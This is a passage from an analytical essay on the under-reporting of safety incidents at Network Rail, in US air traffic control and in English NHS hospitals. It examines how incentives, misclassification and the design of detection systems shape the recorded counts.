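London North West accounts for half of the company's extra reports. The two territories that had been classing the largest shares of their injuries as lost-time, Western and London North Eastern, changed least. Uneven suppression would produce this pattern, but chance would also produce some of it, because a territory with an unusually low count in one half-year will usually have a higher one in the next. The lost-time shares still differed widely after the briefing. Either work in London North West was much more likely to cause lost-time injuries, or managers in the South East and London North Eastern were still recording some lost-time injuries as minor.

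### How many reports were missing

RSSB estimated the number of missing reports by assuming a normal ratio of lost-time to major injuries for the work. If r is that ratio, M the number of major injuries and L the number of lost-time injuries on record, the estimate is r × M − L.

It set r at 3, based on Maintenance's ratio in 2005/06, ratios in similar industries, the ratios after the new briefing, and company-wide ratios of 2.6 to 4.5 in the three years before 2004/05. On that assumption, about 480 lost-time injuries were missing from Infrastructure Projects over five years and 112 from Maintenance over the last two. The two functions had recorded 854, so roughly two in five of their lost-time injuries were missing. Lowering r to 2.7 gives the bottom of the published range of 500 to 600. The estimated shortfall for the whole company is 27% to 34%, and Network Rail (2011) quoted the top of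 that range in its public response.

The Maintenance estimate is better founded, since it assumes only that the function's ratio should have stayed near its earlier level. The Infrastructure Projects estimate is four times as large and depends almost entirely on the choice of r, the assumed ratio. Arup's *AO/022 Data assurance 2011-2012, Q3 Safety Risk Report* (2012), an engineering consultancy's audit of the company's safety figures, took the construction industry's ratio of 2 as the expected norm for project work. It found a ratio of only 1.6 in 2011/12, with the new checks in place. Infrastructure Projects typically had 40 to 60 major injuries a year, or 200 to 300 over the five years, so lowering r by 1 reduces the estimate by 200 to 300 missing injuries.

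| Assumed ratio | Where it comes from | Missing from Infrastructure Projects over five years |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | RSSB's assumption | About 480 |
| 2.5 | The same function after the new briefing | 330 to 380 |
| 2.0 | British construction | 180 to 280 |
| 1.6 | The same function in 2011/12 | 60 to 200 |

The function's yearly ratios imply about 230 major injuries in total, so about 250 injuries would be missing at a ratio of 2. Some injuries are missing even in the bottom row, so the choice of ratio affects the estimated size of the under-reporting but not the evidence that it occurred.

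The lower ratios may well be too low. The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's general workplace safety regulator, thinks employers in most industries under-report less serious injuries, which would make the construction figure of 2 an underestimate. A reader commenting on SHP's *Fear led to Network Rail RIDDOR irregularities* (2011) claimed to have seen a ratio of 8 on the West Coast main line project, whose managers did not punish contractors for reporting. That is one person's recollection, but a ratio of 8 would mean that well over a thousand reports were missing from Infrastructure Projects.

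Network Rail's own case-by-case check of five years of records produced a much smaller number, a net 76 additional lost-time injuries across the whole company. The check could not find injuries that workers hid by struggling through a shift, because those left no record. The company also said that many entries held too little information to reclassify and that it could no longer follow up with the people involved. The 76 is a net figure because the reviewers also moved some injuries out of the lost-time class, and in 2005/06 the count fell by 23. Because the check added nearly as many major injuries as lost-time ones, the company's five-year ratio fell from 2.2 to 2.0, further from the 3 that RSSB considered normal.

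The 76 is thus close to a minimum, and the 500 to 600 is inferred from a ratio. A separate 2009 study for a contractors' safety group also suggests that many contractor incidents never got into the system. Eight firms supplied 3,316 incidents of all kinds from their own databases, and only a third of these were in the industry's national database. Some of the missing incidents fell outside its scope, but most did not.

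### Why lost-time injuries dropped out

RSSB concluded that most of the under-reporting was deliberate, though it found no sign that directors or senior managers had ordered it. It based this on 81 interviews and 36 usable contacts with a confidential line, which the reviewers acknowledged were not a statistical sample. The figures after the briefing are consistent with this conclusion, since a manager can deliberately put an injury in the wrong class, but they are also consistent with many honest mistakes.

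Managers commonly misread the rules in two ways. They thought an injury did not count if the person came back on light duties, and they left out injuries that aggravated an old back or knee problem. The accident form encouraged the first mistake by asking only how many days the person had lost, and the database marked an injury as reportable if the answer was more than three. The form had this gap throughout, so it can't explain the fall in reports by itself. But Network Rail had tightened its management of absence, and more injured people were returning early to light work. The same mistake would then have left more injuries unreported each year, even if managers were no less honest than before.

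In Maintenance, the strongest pressure came from certificates for going 100, 200, 300 or 365 days without a reportable accident. Teams that reached 365 days got fleeces and mugs, and local noticeboards listed each section manager's running total. The certificates also counted towards the league table. In 2009/10, an average unit of 430 people that lost its 365-day certificate because of one lost-time injury also lost 4,300 points, when the year's target was 10,000 points per 100 staff. Managers of the bottom ten units had to explain themselves to the director of maintenance, and section managers travelled to London to see him after a reportable accident. The London meetings appear to have been group discussions about safety, but the section managers expected a reprimand.

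When Network Rail recalculated the 2009/10 league table without the accident measures, no unit moved more than nine places. Managers' safety tours supplied about 40% of the average score, although front-line staff believed that reportable accidents had the biggest effect on a unit's position. Staff said that the table would not stop them reporting, but their managers felt the pressure and could pass it on. Callers to the confidential line described section managers who withheld overtime or gave bad shifts to people who reported accidents. Staff also noticed that senior managers' first question after an accident had changed from "How's the guy?" to "How long is he likely to have off?"

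Workers also had their own reasons for not reporting injuries. Three absences in six months could start a disciplinary process that ended in dismissal, and many believed that time off after an accident counted the same as sick leave. Section managers said they would normally disregard absences caused by accidents, but few front-line staff knew this. Repeated reorganisations also made people afraid that reporting an injury would mark them out for redundancy.

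Some staff learned that the company would not record an accident reported more than 24 hours afterwards. Such a rule would remove the evidence that reporting delays can provide, because every report in the database would look prompt. A sprain reported only after it got worse over a weekend would be missing.

Contractors had more to lose from reporting injuries, because Network Rail compared their accident rates with its own when deciding whom to hire. In 2006 it suspended Carillion, a large construction company, from bidding for new work over its safety record, and some in the industry believed that Carillion had been punished for reporting honestly. A few contractors had an unwritten policy of not reporting, some paid injured workers to come back on light duties, and others moved hours between projects to lower the accident rate without reducing accidents. Perhaps 80% of contract work went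 to people without guaranteed hours. After an accident, these workers and colleagues who had been nearby could wait up to ten days without pay for the results of drug and alcohol tests.

The confidential line met some of the same resistance. RSSB had asked Network Rail, the contractors and the unions to circulate a notice about it, but many staff never saw one, in some cases because their line manager had deliberately held it back. The review team extended the deadline and received a few more contacts. Of the 36 usable contacts, 19 came from Maintenance, five from managers at contractors, and none from anyone listed as a front-line worker at a contractor. The review team estimated that about 80% of the missing reports belonged to Infrastructure Projects, where contractors did most of the work, so the number of contacts from each group was a poor guide to where reports were missing.

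### Bonuses

According to SHP's *Rail bosses rewarded despite safety reporting concerns*, Unite's main complaint was about money, and it wanted Network Rail to recover part of the £2.36 million in bonuses that seven directors had received. RSSB found that no bonus formula for Network Rail's own staff included the accident rate. The committee that set directors' bonuses could take safety into account, and it had noted a reported 30% fall in the accident rate, which later proved to be wrong. It still cut the directors' award by a fifth, mainly because of the year's deaths, and the review judged that accurate figures would have made little or no difference.

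That is better evidence on whether the directors gained from the missing reports than on whether bonuses discouraged reporting lower down. Regional maintenance directors' personal performance schedules included the accident rate, and unit managers' schedules included their league table score. These assessments affected their share of the bonus pool. At one contractor, a single reportable accident cut the company's bonus by 10% to 15%. The review mentions all of this but does not treat the indirect link between accident figures and bonuses at Network Rail as a significant cause.

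### Why managers believed the fall

Directors had a reasonable explanation for the falling accident rate. They had issued better gloves and banned the knives that workers used to strip cables, which should prevent cuts more than broken legs. The ratio of major to minor injuries could therefore rise without any under-reporting. In a letter to the union before the company's 2010 annual meeting, reported by Railnews (2010), the chief executive, Iain Coucher, conceded some under-reporting but also pointed to the thousands of workers who had moved in-house from contractors. He accepted that the rate of major injuries had gone up.

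The company's own figures did not fit well with the explanation that gloves had reduced injuries. Fewer cuts should have meant fewer minor injuries as well, yet the number of minor injuries for each major one rose from 14 to 18. After the briefing, the largest clear increase in lost-time injuries came from slips, trips and falls, which gloves do not prevent. Nobody made these comparisons at the time because nobody at Network Rail monitored the ratio between injury classes, and directors' safety training did not cover it. Members of the panel overseeing the review added that senior managers were more willing to hear good news than bad.

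In 2008 Network Rail began to follow an index that weights each injury by its severity, with ten major injuries or 200 lost-time injuries equal to one death. This corrected the main fault of the accident rate, but it made the gap in reporting even harder to see because lost-time injuries now counted for so little. Including the missing lost-time injuries would have raised the 2009/10 index by only about 5.5%.

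### Reporting after the review

Network Rail dropped its accident-rate targets at every level except the national one, which the government required, and stopped linking bonuses to the targets. Its staff began routinely comparing the ratio of lost-time to major injuries with industry norms. Arup found that Maintenance's ratio had risen from 0.95 in 2009/10 to 4.5 in the first seven periods of 2011/12. The 0.95 is lower than the corrected 1.5 in the first table, probably because it comes from the original records. Because of these changes, the auditors raised their grade for the reliability of the accident rate by one step, from B3 to B2.

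A ratio of 4.5 is higher than Maintenance reached in any of the five years under review. Staff may have been reporting more fully, major injuries may have become rarer, or managers may have started putting doubtful cases in the higher class to be safe. Managers knew by then that head office was watching the ratio, so it is weaker evidence than it was in 2010, when nobody had a reason to influence it. RSSB had recommended following the ratio as a broad check on data quality but warned against treating 3 as a rigid standard, because risks differ between functions and contractors.

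The next audit, Arup's *Review of Safety Data, 2012-13* (2013), compared six large contractors' accident records with ORR's. Four matched. The other two had reported more accidents than ORR's records contained, for reasons the auditors could not fully establish, and ORR's system did not issue receipts. Some reports can therefore go missing after an employer has sent them. This kind of comparison would not find an injury that the contractor had never recorded.

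According to RailUK's account of ORR's 2011 safety report, workforce safety was still improving even though Network Rail was reporting more minor injuries. Separately, ORR thought it reasonable to conclude that the same weak procedures and culture had affected reports of work-related illness, which the review had not examined. In its 2024–25 assessment, ORR still uses an index of deaths and weighted injuries, alongside its own inspections, near misses and judgements of each company's safety culture.

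## US air traffic control errors before and after automatic detection

Network Rail's unreported injuries left few records outside the company's own forms. Air traffic control errors are easier to check, because radar tracks aircraft whether or not anyone files a report. An investigator can replay the recording, measure how close two aircraft came and compare that with what staff wrote down. Government inspectors did this at Dallas-Fort Worth in 2004 and again in 2007. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control, later extended automatic detection to the facilities that had relied on people to report.

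### How a loss of separation enters the count

Controllers must keep aircraft at least 5 miles apart horizontally or 1,000 to 2,000 feet apart vertically at high altitude, and usually 3 miles or 1,000 feet near airports. A loss of separation occurs when two aircraft meet neither minimum. *FAA's Process for Reporting and Investigating Operational Errors* (DOT Office of Inspector General, 2009) explains that staff then decide who caused it. They record an operational error if the controller did, a pilot deviation if the pilot did, and both if both did. If they conclude that the aircraft stayed far enough apart, they record a non-event.

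The FAA graded operational errors by how much of the required distance between aircraft was left: under 34% for category A, 34% to 75% for B, and 75% to 90% for C. It treated anything above 90% as a minor "proximity event".

An event can enter the count because the controller reports it, a supervisor notices it or hears about it from a pilot or a neighbouring facility, or software raises an alert when radar shows aircraft closer than the minimum separation. In the early 2000s, only the 20 centres that handle high-altitude traffic had such software. The other 504 facilities, airport towers and the approach facilities (TRACONs) that guide aircraft to and from airports, relied on people.

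*Alleged Cover-up of Operational Errors at DFW TRACON* (2005), a report by the Department of Transportation's Inspector General, compared the 20 centres, which had detection software, with the 504 other facilities, which did not. In the year to September 2003, the centres recorded 684 operational errors and the other facilities 501. The centres handled only about a quarter of the traffic, so they recorded about four times as many errors per operation. Some of that gap may be real, since the centres' 5-mile minimum separation is easier to break than a 3-mile one. But outsiders such as pilots and airport staff were the first to identify 22% of the errors at towers and approach facilities, against 4% at the centres. The software probably lowered the centres' figure by detecting errors before outsiders reported them, but the 22% still shows that facilities without it often learned of their errors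 from someone else.

### Errors recorded as pilot deviations or non-events at Dallas-Fort Worth

In 2004 Anne Whiteman, an FAA employee at Dallas-Fort Worth, told the federal office for whistleblowers that managers at the approach facility were covering up operational errors. Inspectors found that since about 1996 supervisors had only asked controllers whether they had kept their aircraft apart, and closed the case if the controllers said yes. A written order from October 2000 banned the use of recorded radar data until someone had declared an error.

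From 1 January to 24 June 2004 the facility declared two operational errors. Its new manager, who had not known about the ban, then told supervisors to replay the recordings for every suspected error. The facility declared 36 errors in the rest of the year, 28 of moderate severity and none of high severity. If controllers made errors at the same rate all year, the facility had previously recorded about 6% of the errors that the new practice would have caught. The count of 36 is probably still too low, because supervisors replayed recordings only when someone suspected an error.

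Controllers had good reason to say yes, since FAA policy was to take a controller off radar duty and order retraining after an error. One supervisor said the former manager had told him his own ratings depended partly on the number of errors. The facility had also briefly offered everyone four hours off for 90 days without an error, much like Network Rail's certificates. The inspectors did not think this offer mattered much, and it came about five years before the scheme.

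The FAA promised two years of unannounced checks, but the last one took place in June 2005. According to the DOT Office of Inspector General's *Alleged Cover-up of Operational Errors at DFW TRACON* (2008), managers now replayed the recordings and misclassified 62 events between November 2005 and July 2007, recording 39 as pilot deviations and 23 as non-events. In ten of these events, an aircraft entered another controller's airspace without coordination. The other 52 were operational errors, and 15 of those belonged in categories A and B.

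Network Rail managers moved injuries into a milder class to protect a target, whereas managers at Dallas-Fort Worth recorded controllers' errors as pilot deviations. Recording them this way also hid their severity, because the FAA did not grade pilot deviations. When the DOT Office of Inspector General applied the FAA's scale to 478 pilot deviations from fiscal 2007, it estimated that a third would have been category A or B. Changing the recorded cause removes both severe and minor errors from the controllers' count, so the severity mix of the remaining errors may not change.

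The inspectors found the misclassification by replaying recordings from Dallas-Fort Worth and other approach facilities. From March to mid-July 2007, 8 of the 32 pilot deviations declared at Dallas-Fort Worth should have been classified as operational errors, compared with 14 of 533 elsewhere. The inspectors also found that managers chose whichever of three radar sensors showed the largest gap between aircraft, and ignored regional staff who told them some cases were obvious errors. They concluded that the misclassification was intentional but could not establish a specific motive. The Office of Special Counsel, the whistleblower agency, said managers had done it to record fewer controller errors.

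The FAA had missed all this in its own checks. In March 2007, its auditors praised the facility's reviews of incidents, and that August the FAA named it the region's large approach facility of the year, partly for its low number of errors.

Dallas-Fort Worth seems to have been unusual. The 2009 audit examined 372 pilot deviations and non-events from 13 other facilities and found that staff had misclassified three. From the pilot deviations in that sample, the auditors projected between one and seven misclassified pilot deviations nationwide in fiscal 2007. That projection is hard to reconcile with the 14 that the earlier investigation had found at other approach facilities in under five months of the same year, although both imply a far lower rate than at Dallas-Fort Worth.

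Approach facilities also had to review two hours of their own radar data each month, which could turn up errors that nobody had reported. They found no operational errors in these reviews during the six months before the FAA stopped announcing which data its headquarters would check, and ten in the three months after.

### The rise in counted errors from 2009 to 2010

In July 2008 the FAA started the Air Traffic Safety Action Program (ATSAP), which allows controllers to report events and safety problems confidentially. Analysts remove the reporter's name, and a committee with one member each from management, the controllers' union and the FAA's oversight office decides whether to accept the report. If the committee accepts it, the FAA can't discipline the controller. ATSAP reached every facility in October 2010 and had collected more than 41,000 reports by the end of 2011, according to the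 DOT Office of Inspector General's *Long Term Success of ATSAP Will Require Improvements in Oversight* (2012).

Operational errors stayed between 1,234 and 1,391 a year from fiscal 2006 to 2009, then rose by 53% in fiscal 2010, from 1,234 to 1,887. The FAA said most of the rise came from better reporting, through ATSAP and through the Traffic Analysis and Review Program (TARP), its new detection software for approach facilities. The DOT Office of Inspector General disagreed in part in *FAA's Efforts to Track and Mitigate Air Traffic Losses of Separation* (2013), noting that errors also rose by 39% at the high-altitude centres, where detection software had been running for years. Another 147 of the new errors were landings in Southern California. The approach facility there had a waiver that let aircraft landing at the same time fly closer together than normal, until the FAA's oversight office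 revoked it as unsafe and reclassified the landings as errors.

The Inspector General did not divide up the rest of the rise, but the published figures allow a rough split.

| Operational errors | Fiscal 2009 | Fiscal 2010 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-altitude centres, with automatic detection | 353 | 489 | 136 (39%) |
| Towers and approach facilities, without the reclassified landings | 881 | 1,251 | 370 (42%) |
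| Reclassified Southern California landings | – | 147 | 147 |
| All facilities | 1,234 | 1,887 | 653 (53%) |

Excluding the Southern California landings, errors rose almost as fast at the centres as at the facilities that relied on people to report them. If the 39% rise at the centres was real and errors rose at the same rate everywhere, better reporting would account for only about 30 of the 653 additional errors. That share is much smaller than the FAA suggested, and smaller than the Inspector General claimed to have shown.

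The calculation depends heavily on the centres, though, where staff still had to decide whether each automatic alert was a controller's error. During these years the FAA gave investigators better replay tools and became stricter about controllers who failed to correct a pilot's faulty readback of an instruction. Both changes could have raised the centres' count even if no more aircraft came too close together.

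The FAA's explanation also has problems. In early 2009 the agency planned to use TARP only for the monthly two-hour audits, so the software probably found few errors in fiscal 2010. ATSAP reports were not added directly to the official count. The programme may still have raised the count indirectly, because a controller protected from discipline risks less by also telling a supervisor.

The severity figures do not settle the question.

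| | Fiscal 2009 | Fiscal 2010 | Fiscal 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational errors | 1,234 | 1,887 | 1,895 |
| Category A errors | 37 | 43 | 55 |
| Category A share | 3.0% | 2.3% | 2.9% |
| Category A and B errors per million operations | 2.44 | 3.32 | – |

The category A share fell in 2010, as expected if staff had started reporting more minor errors, but a change that small could easily be chance. The rate of A and B errors together rose by 36%, which suggests a real increase. However, some of the Southern California landings may have been category B, and staff at Dallas-Fort Worth had left serious errors out of the count too.

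Error counts depend partly on how the FAA classifies events. In August 2011 controllers at Charlotte cleared 157 take-offs and landings while part of a disabled airliner stuck out into the runway's protected area. The FAA first classified these as runway incursions, then reclassified them as non-events. Had it counted them, the total number of runway incursions for fiscal 2011 would have been about 9% above the previous year's instead of level with it.

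### Signatures in the confidential reports

About half of all ATSAP event reports described something missing from the FAA's official database. In fiscal 2011 there were 5,279 of these "unknown" reports, nearly three times the official number of operational errors. The two figures should not be added together, because event reports also cover potential losses of separation and other hazards, several people may report the same event, and the committees did not check unknown reports with the facility, to avoid exposing the reporter. Still, controllers were evidently reporting a good deal in confidence that their managers did not know.

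ATSAP also shows how a reporting channel's rules can create or hide a warning sign. By July 2011 six employees had each filed more than 100 reports, which would increase the share of reports coming from a few people even if nobody else had stopped reporting. The committees could not easily see this because the system did not link reports by the same person. Delays were also hard to interpret. Controllers were supposed to report within 24 hours if others already knew of the event, but on management's instructions, committees ignored the dates of some late reports to make the programme more popular. The Inspector General objected that a controller could then wait to report until someone was about to discover the event. The threat of discovery would prompt these late reports, so an increase in them would not mean that controllers had become more afraid to report.

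### What automatic detection adds, and what it misses

Patterns in severity, reporters, anonymity and delay can only suggest that the probability of reporting an error has changed. Automatic detection lets analysts estimate that probability directly, by matching staff reports to software alerts and calculating the share of confirmed alerts that someone also reported. A report with no matching alert points to something the software missed.

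The FAA had both sets of data but, as far as the DOT Office of Inspector General knew, had never compared them. The Inspector General wanted the FAA to add the unknown ATSAP losses of separation to the official count. The FAA cited legal and technical obstacles and said TARP captured the vast majority of losses anyway, a claim the comparison would have tested.

By September 2012 TARP was running at all radar approach facilities, and the FAA said the system produced ten times as much data on losses of separation as before. Staff had to review the alerts, and the FAA expected 600 to 900 additional reports a day, compared with an official count of about five errors a day in fiscal 2011. The FAA had also moved investigations from the facilities to three regional offices, partly because the Inspector General did not want local managers to control them. Those offices had 16 investigators in total.

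The regional staff therefore investigated only losses in which less than 70% of the required distance remained. Anyone who sets automatic alerts for AI agents also has to decide which cases to count. A loose threshold buries reviewers in trivial cases. TARP measures distance to a hundredth of a mile, and managers worried that it would flag errors too small for a controller to see on a radar screen. Some alerts are also false, for example when military aircraft are flying in formation and the usual minimum does not apply. A strict threshold can miss real danger. The FAA's risk reviews could leave out two converging aircraft that avoided a collision only because of a cockpit warning, if they still had more than 66% of the required distance between them.

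Automatic counts are also comparable over time only if the definition of an error stays fixed. The high-altitude centres recorded 684 errors in fiscal 2003 and 353 in fiscal 2009, with the software running in both years. Some of that fall may reflect the FAA's decision to treat the smallest losses of separation as proximity events rather than errors. TARP could not work with the equipment at a few facilities, including Honolulu and San Juan, which still depended on controllers to report errors.

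### The 2025 collision near Washington

On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter and a regional airliner collided over the Potomac River, about half a mile from Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published a preliminary report that March. The Aviationist's *NTSB Issues Preliminary Report on Potomac River Mid-Air Collision* (2025) describes the report as finding a concerning history of near misses around the airport. The Air Current, a trade publication, reports a nearly identical close call at the same spot in May 2013, after which both aircraft landed safely.

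For the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), investigators reviewed recorded aircraft positions and the reports that pilots and controllers had filed, including those to ATSAP. They criticised the FAA and the Army for failing to share and analyse safety data before the accident. The probable cause, quoted in the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives' *Crash of a Canadair CRJ-701ER in Washington DC*, includes the FAA's failure to regularly review helicopter routes and the available data, and to act on recommendations to reduce the risk of a collision there. Because the FAA had received both data and warnings, a lack of reports can't be the main explanation for the accident.

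A count of losses of separation might not have revealed the danger either. The helicopter's crew had said they could see the airliner and asked to keep clear of it by eye, and the controller approved. Under this procedure, called visual separation, the pilot takes over responsibility for avoiding the other aircraft, and two aircraft can pass very close without breaking the usual minimum. The NTSB criticised how heavily controllers near the airport relied on it. To find such encounters, an analyst has to search the position data for aircraft that came close to each other, whether or not anyone broke a rule.

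## Incident reports in English hospitals

Hospitals have no automatic record of their mistakes. The closest equivalent is a patient's case notes, which doctors and nurses write to treat the patient and reviewers can later search for signs of harm. England's National Health Service (NHS) also has the world's largest database of patient safety reports, so researchers can study how much harm staff report, and regulators have tried to identify hospitals that report too little.

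The National Reporting and Learning System (NRLS) collected incident reports from English hospitals from 2003 to June 2024. A nurse who gave a patient the wrong drug, or saw a colleague do it, filled in a form on the hospital's software, and a hospital team later sent it to the national system. About 99% of national reports took this route, according to the UK Statistics Authority's *Assessment of compliance with the Code of Practice for Official Statistics* (2015). Staff, patients and members of the public sent the rest through a web form.

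NHS England's *NRLS organisation patient safety incident reports* (2021) defines the five harm classes from which the person reporting chose. "No harm" covered incidents that staff caught in time and incidents that reached a patient without hurting them. Low harm meant extra observation or minor treatment, moderate harm meant short-term harm that needed further treatment, and severe harm meant permanent or long-term harm. The fifth class was death. Reporters were supposed to grade the harm that actually happened, but some graded what could have happened, so a near miss could enter the figures as severe harm.

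Most reporting was voluntary. According to the UK Statistics Authority, from April 2010 trusts (the public bodies that run NHS hospitals) had to notify the Care Quality Commission (CQC), which regulates health care in England, of incidents that caused moderate harm, severe harm or death, and did so through the NRLS. Guidance notes from NHS England (2021) describe a narrower duty, covering deaths in certain circumstances and some other types of incident. On either description, the duty applies only after somebody has decided how much harm an incident did, so a member of staff who grades moderate harm as low removes the duty to report it.

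NHS England treats the total number of incident reports as a measure of how willing staff are to report. It says a rise reflects a better reporting culture and a fall is not evidence that care has become safer. The UK Statistics Authority accepted that a high count need not mean poor care, but noted that a trust with few reports may have few incidents. It refused to class the figures as National Statistics, an official mark of quality, because NHS England did not know enough about how complete and accurate they were.

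Trusts reported 2,090,718 incidents as happening between April 2020 and March 2021, the first year of the pandemic, 6% fewer than in the year before. The mix of harm classes barely changed, but the mix of incident types did. Hospitals had postponed planned operations, and in specialist hospitals, reports about treatments and procedures fell by 35%. In general hospitals, reports about admissions, transfers and discharges fell by 22%, while reports about ongoing care rose by 6.5%. Reports fell most where hospitals were doing less work, so fewer patients probably explain much of the decline. Some exhausted staff may also have not reported incidents, and NHS England warns against comparing that year with earlier ones.

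### Who reports, and what they report

Howell, Burns and colleagues (2015), in *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?*, analysed 5,879,954 reports from 148 trusts that ran general hospitals, covering January 2003 to May 2013. Reporters graded 70.3% of the incidents as harmless and 0.9% as severe harm or death.

The harm class depended a good deal on where the report came from. Reports from pharmacies had three times the odds of being harmless. Howell and colleagues suggest this is because pharmacists routinely check patients' medicines and catch errors, though more near misses may also happen there. A trust that hired more pharmacists to check prescriptions could see its share of severe reports fall even if nothing changed on the wards.

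Doctors filed fewer reports than other staff, but their reports had about three times the odds of concerning a death (odds ratio 3.04, 95% interval 2.43 to 3.80). For harm of any kind, the odds were only about 9% higher. These ratios don't show how often doctors report the fatal mistakes they see. If doctors reported one fatal mistake in ten and one harmless slip in a hundred, deaths would be overrepresented in their reports even though 90% of fatal mistakes went unreported.

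This difference makes it harder to detect suppressed reporting from the mix of severities. The share of severe reports rises, as expected, if nurses stop reporting while doctors continue, but it falls if doctors stop while nurses continue, because doctors are the most likely to report deaths.

Reporter concentration would reveal such a change, but the NRLS could hardly measure it. The field for the reporter's profession was optional, and reporters or their trusts filled it in on only 16.06% of reports. Every comparison between professions therefore depends on about 944,000 of the 5.9 million reports. If doctors had filed 10% of the reports that named a profession, their share of all reports could be anywhere from 1.6% to 86%, depending on how many of the unlabelled reports were theirs. The upper figure is implausible, but the data can't exclude it. The unlabelled reports are also unlikely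 to be a random sample, since whole trusts may have used software that didn't pass the field on.

None of the 16 fields that Howell and colleagues checked shows whether the reporter gave a name, so the share of anonymous reports can't be calculated from them. The incident date was recorded in 85% of reports and the harm class in 99%. Of the four signatures, the national data were well suited to measuring the severity mix and moderately suited to measuring delay.

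### Reporting rates, mortality and staff surveys

Howell and colleagues also asked whether hospitals that reported more were safer or more dangerous. They compared trusts' reporting rates in 2011 with the Summary Hospital-level Mortality Indicator, which measures deaths in hospital or soon after discharge against the number expected given patients' age and illnesses. The correlation was −0.01. With about 148 trusts, the 95% interval runs from roughly −0.17 to 0.15, so any link is weak. Researchers who found no link in earlier NRLS data blamed the low level of reporting at the time, but no link appeared in 2011 either, after reporting had grown greatly.

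One would expect a correlation near zero if safer hospitals had fewer incidents but reported more of them, because the two effects would cancel out. It would also appear if reporting had nothing to do with safety. Howell and colleagues concluded that regulators should not use reporting rates to judge how safe a hospital is.

The annual NHS staff survey provided a different kind of check because it asks staff directly about incidents and how their trust responds to them.

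| What staff said in the survey | Correlation with the trust's reporting rate | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| The trust encourages reporting | 0.26 | below 0.01 |
| The trust tells staff about incidents | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| Staff hear what changed after reports | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| "I reported an incident in the last month" | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| The trust punishes people involved in incidents | −0.18 | 0.03 |
| The trust keeps reports confidential | 0.17 | 0.04 |
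| The trust acts to prevent repeats | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| "I saw an incident in the last month" | 0.09 | 0.29 |
| The trust treats people involved fairly | 0.07 | 0.37 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a correlation at least that strong if there were no real link. Trusts where staff expected confidentiality and feedback had more reports, and trusts where staff expected punishment had fewer. The links are weak, and even the strongest accounts for only about 7% of the variation between trusts. With nine questions tested, one or two of the weaker results could be chance. These figures do not support Howell and colleagues' description of staff perception as a "strong moderator" of reporting.

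The question about whether staff had seen an incident may be the most useful of the nine. If reporting rates mainly reflected how much went wrong, trusts where more staff had seen an incident should have had clearly higher rates, and they did not. However, staff in a careful hospital may notice more incidents, and staff who are afraid to report them may also be wary of a survey, so the answers are not a fully independent measure of how much went wrong.

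Patients' legal claims are more independent of incident reporting, because a patient can sue whether or not a nurse has filed a report. Trusts with more claims per bed reported more incidents that caused harm, which suggests that reports of harm carry some information about real harm. Howell and colleagues also say, in their abstract and conclusion, that trusts with more reports overall had fewer claims. Their tables do not support this. The correlation between claims per bed and the overall reporting rate was −0.15 (p = 0.12), and after adjustment for other features of the trusts the p-value was 0.49.

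### Harmful events that nobody reported

The argument that suppression raises the share of severe reports assumes that severe events get reported. Sari and colleagues tested something close to this assumption in a 2007 BMJ study that compared the case notes from 1,006 admissions to one NHS hospital with the incident reports filed there. According to Howell and colleagues' summary, the reporting system identified only 5% of the errors that harmed patients.

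When reporting rates are this low, a small change in how often staff report can outweigh a large change in safety. If staff went from reporting 5% of harmful events to reporting 6%, reports of harm would rise by a fifth even if the number of harmful events stayed the same. If the hospital also prevented a tenth of those events, reports of harm would still rise by 8%.

The result comes from a single hospital in the early years of the NRLS, so it does not justify multiplying national totals by twenty. The share was higher but still low in the United States, where the health department's inspector general reported in 2012 that hospitals' incident systems captured 14% of the adverse events suffered by patients on Medicare, the federal insurance scheme mainly for people over 65. One reason was that staff did not know which events counted as harm. For example, a nurse who regards a bedsore as an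 ordinary part of a long illness does not report it, even with nothing to hide.

Both percentages cover harm of every degree, including harm that soon passed, so they don't show how often staff report the worst events. Other figures suggest that even the most severe categories are unreliable. Across the five types of trust, the 2020–21 figures include 6,150 reports of death and 5,830 of severe harm, whereas an accident pyramid should have fewer deaths than cases of severe harm. In mental health trusts, where self-harm was the most common type of incident, reports of death outnumbered reports of severe harm by 2,892 to 1,588. Some of this difference may be real, but severe harm may also be undercounted, because permanent damage often becomes clear only after a patient has gone home, and a reporter who is unsure whether damage will last can choose "moderate".

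Deaths are also a less useful benchmark in hospitals than in construction. Many people die in hospital of the illness that brought them there, so a death is counted as an incident only if someone judges that a failure in care caused it. Trusts' rates of reported deaths correlated only weakly (0.16) with their mortality indicator. Howell and colleagues cite a study of case records in which the indicator was itself only weakly associated with the proportion of deaths that better care could have avoided. They recommend comparing the deaths that hospitals report with the avoidable deaths that reviewers find in case notes.

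Doctors report relatively few incidents, which is a particular problem here because they are often best placed to judge whether treatment caused a death. Studies that Howell and colleagues cite mention several reasons for not reporting, including worry about reputation, disapproval from colleagues, a lack of useful feedback and uncertainty about whose job it is to report. That uncertainty could leave a serious event unreported when everyone involved assumes someone else has filed the form.

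### The government's rating of hospitals' reporting

In June 2014 the government published ratings of how openly hospital trusts reported incidents. *NHS rated on open and honest reporting culture*, the press release announcing them, lists five components:

- potential under-reporting of incidents to the NRLS
- potential under-reporting of deaths and severe harm
- the proportion of reported incidents that were harmful
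- whether the trust sent reports to the NRLS at least monthly
- staff survey answers on whether incident reporting was fair and effective

The release does not give the cut-offs or the weight of each part. National Health Executive's *A fifth of trusts ‘under-reporting’ mistakes* (2014) reported that the assessment found 29 of 141 trusts were under-recording incidents. The assessment rated 18% of trusts good, 62% okay and 20% poor.

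The design made some sense because low totals could reveal trusts where staff had stopped reporting incidents of every severity, a problem that the proportion of harmful reports would miss. The staff survey also added evidence from outside the reports. The rating did not use data on the type of staff who reported, which the NRLS could not have supplied reliably.

But safe trusts have low totals too. The release called the first two components "potential" under-reporting, but the magazine left out the word "potential". The third component also penalised trusts for the kind of care they provided. In 2020–21, 78% of incidents reported by ambulance trusts were harmless, compared with 52% at community trusts, which mostly provide nursing and therapy outside hospitals. General hospitals differ less from one another, but incidents reported in pharmacy and maternity are unusually likely to be harmless,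 so the size of those departments affects a hospital's proportion. When officials reward a low proportion of harmful incidents, managers can also improve their trust's rating by grading low harm as no harm. Network Rail's league table created the same kind of incentive.

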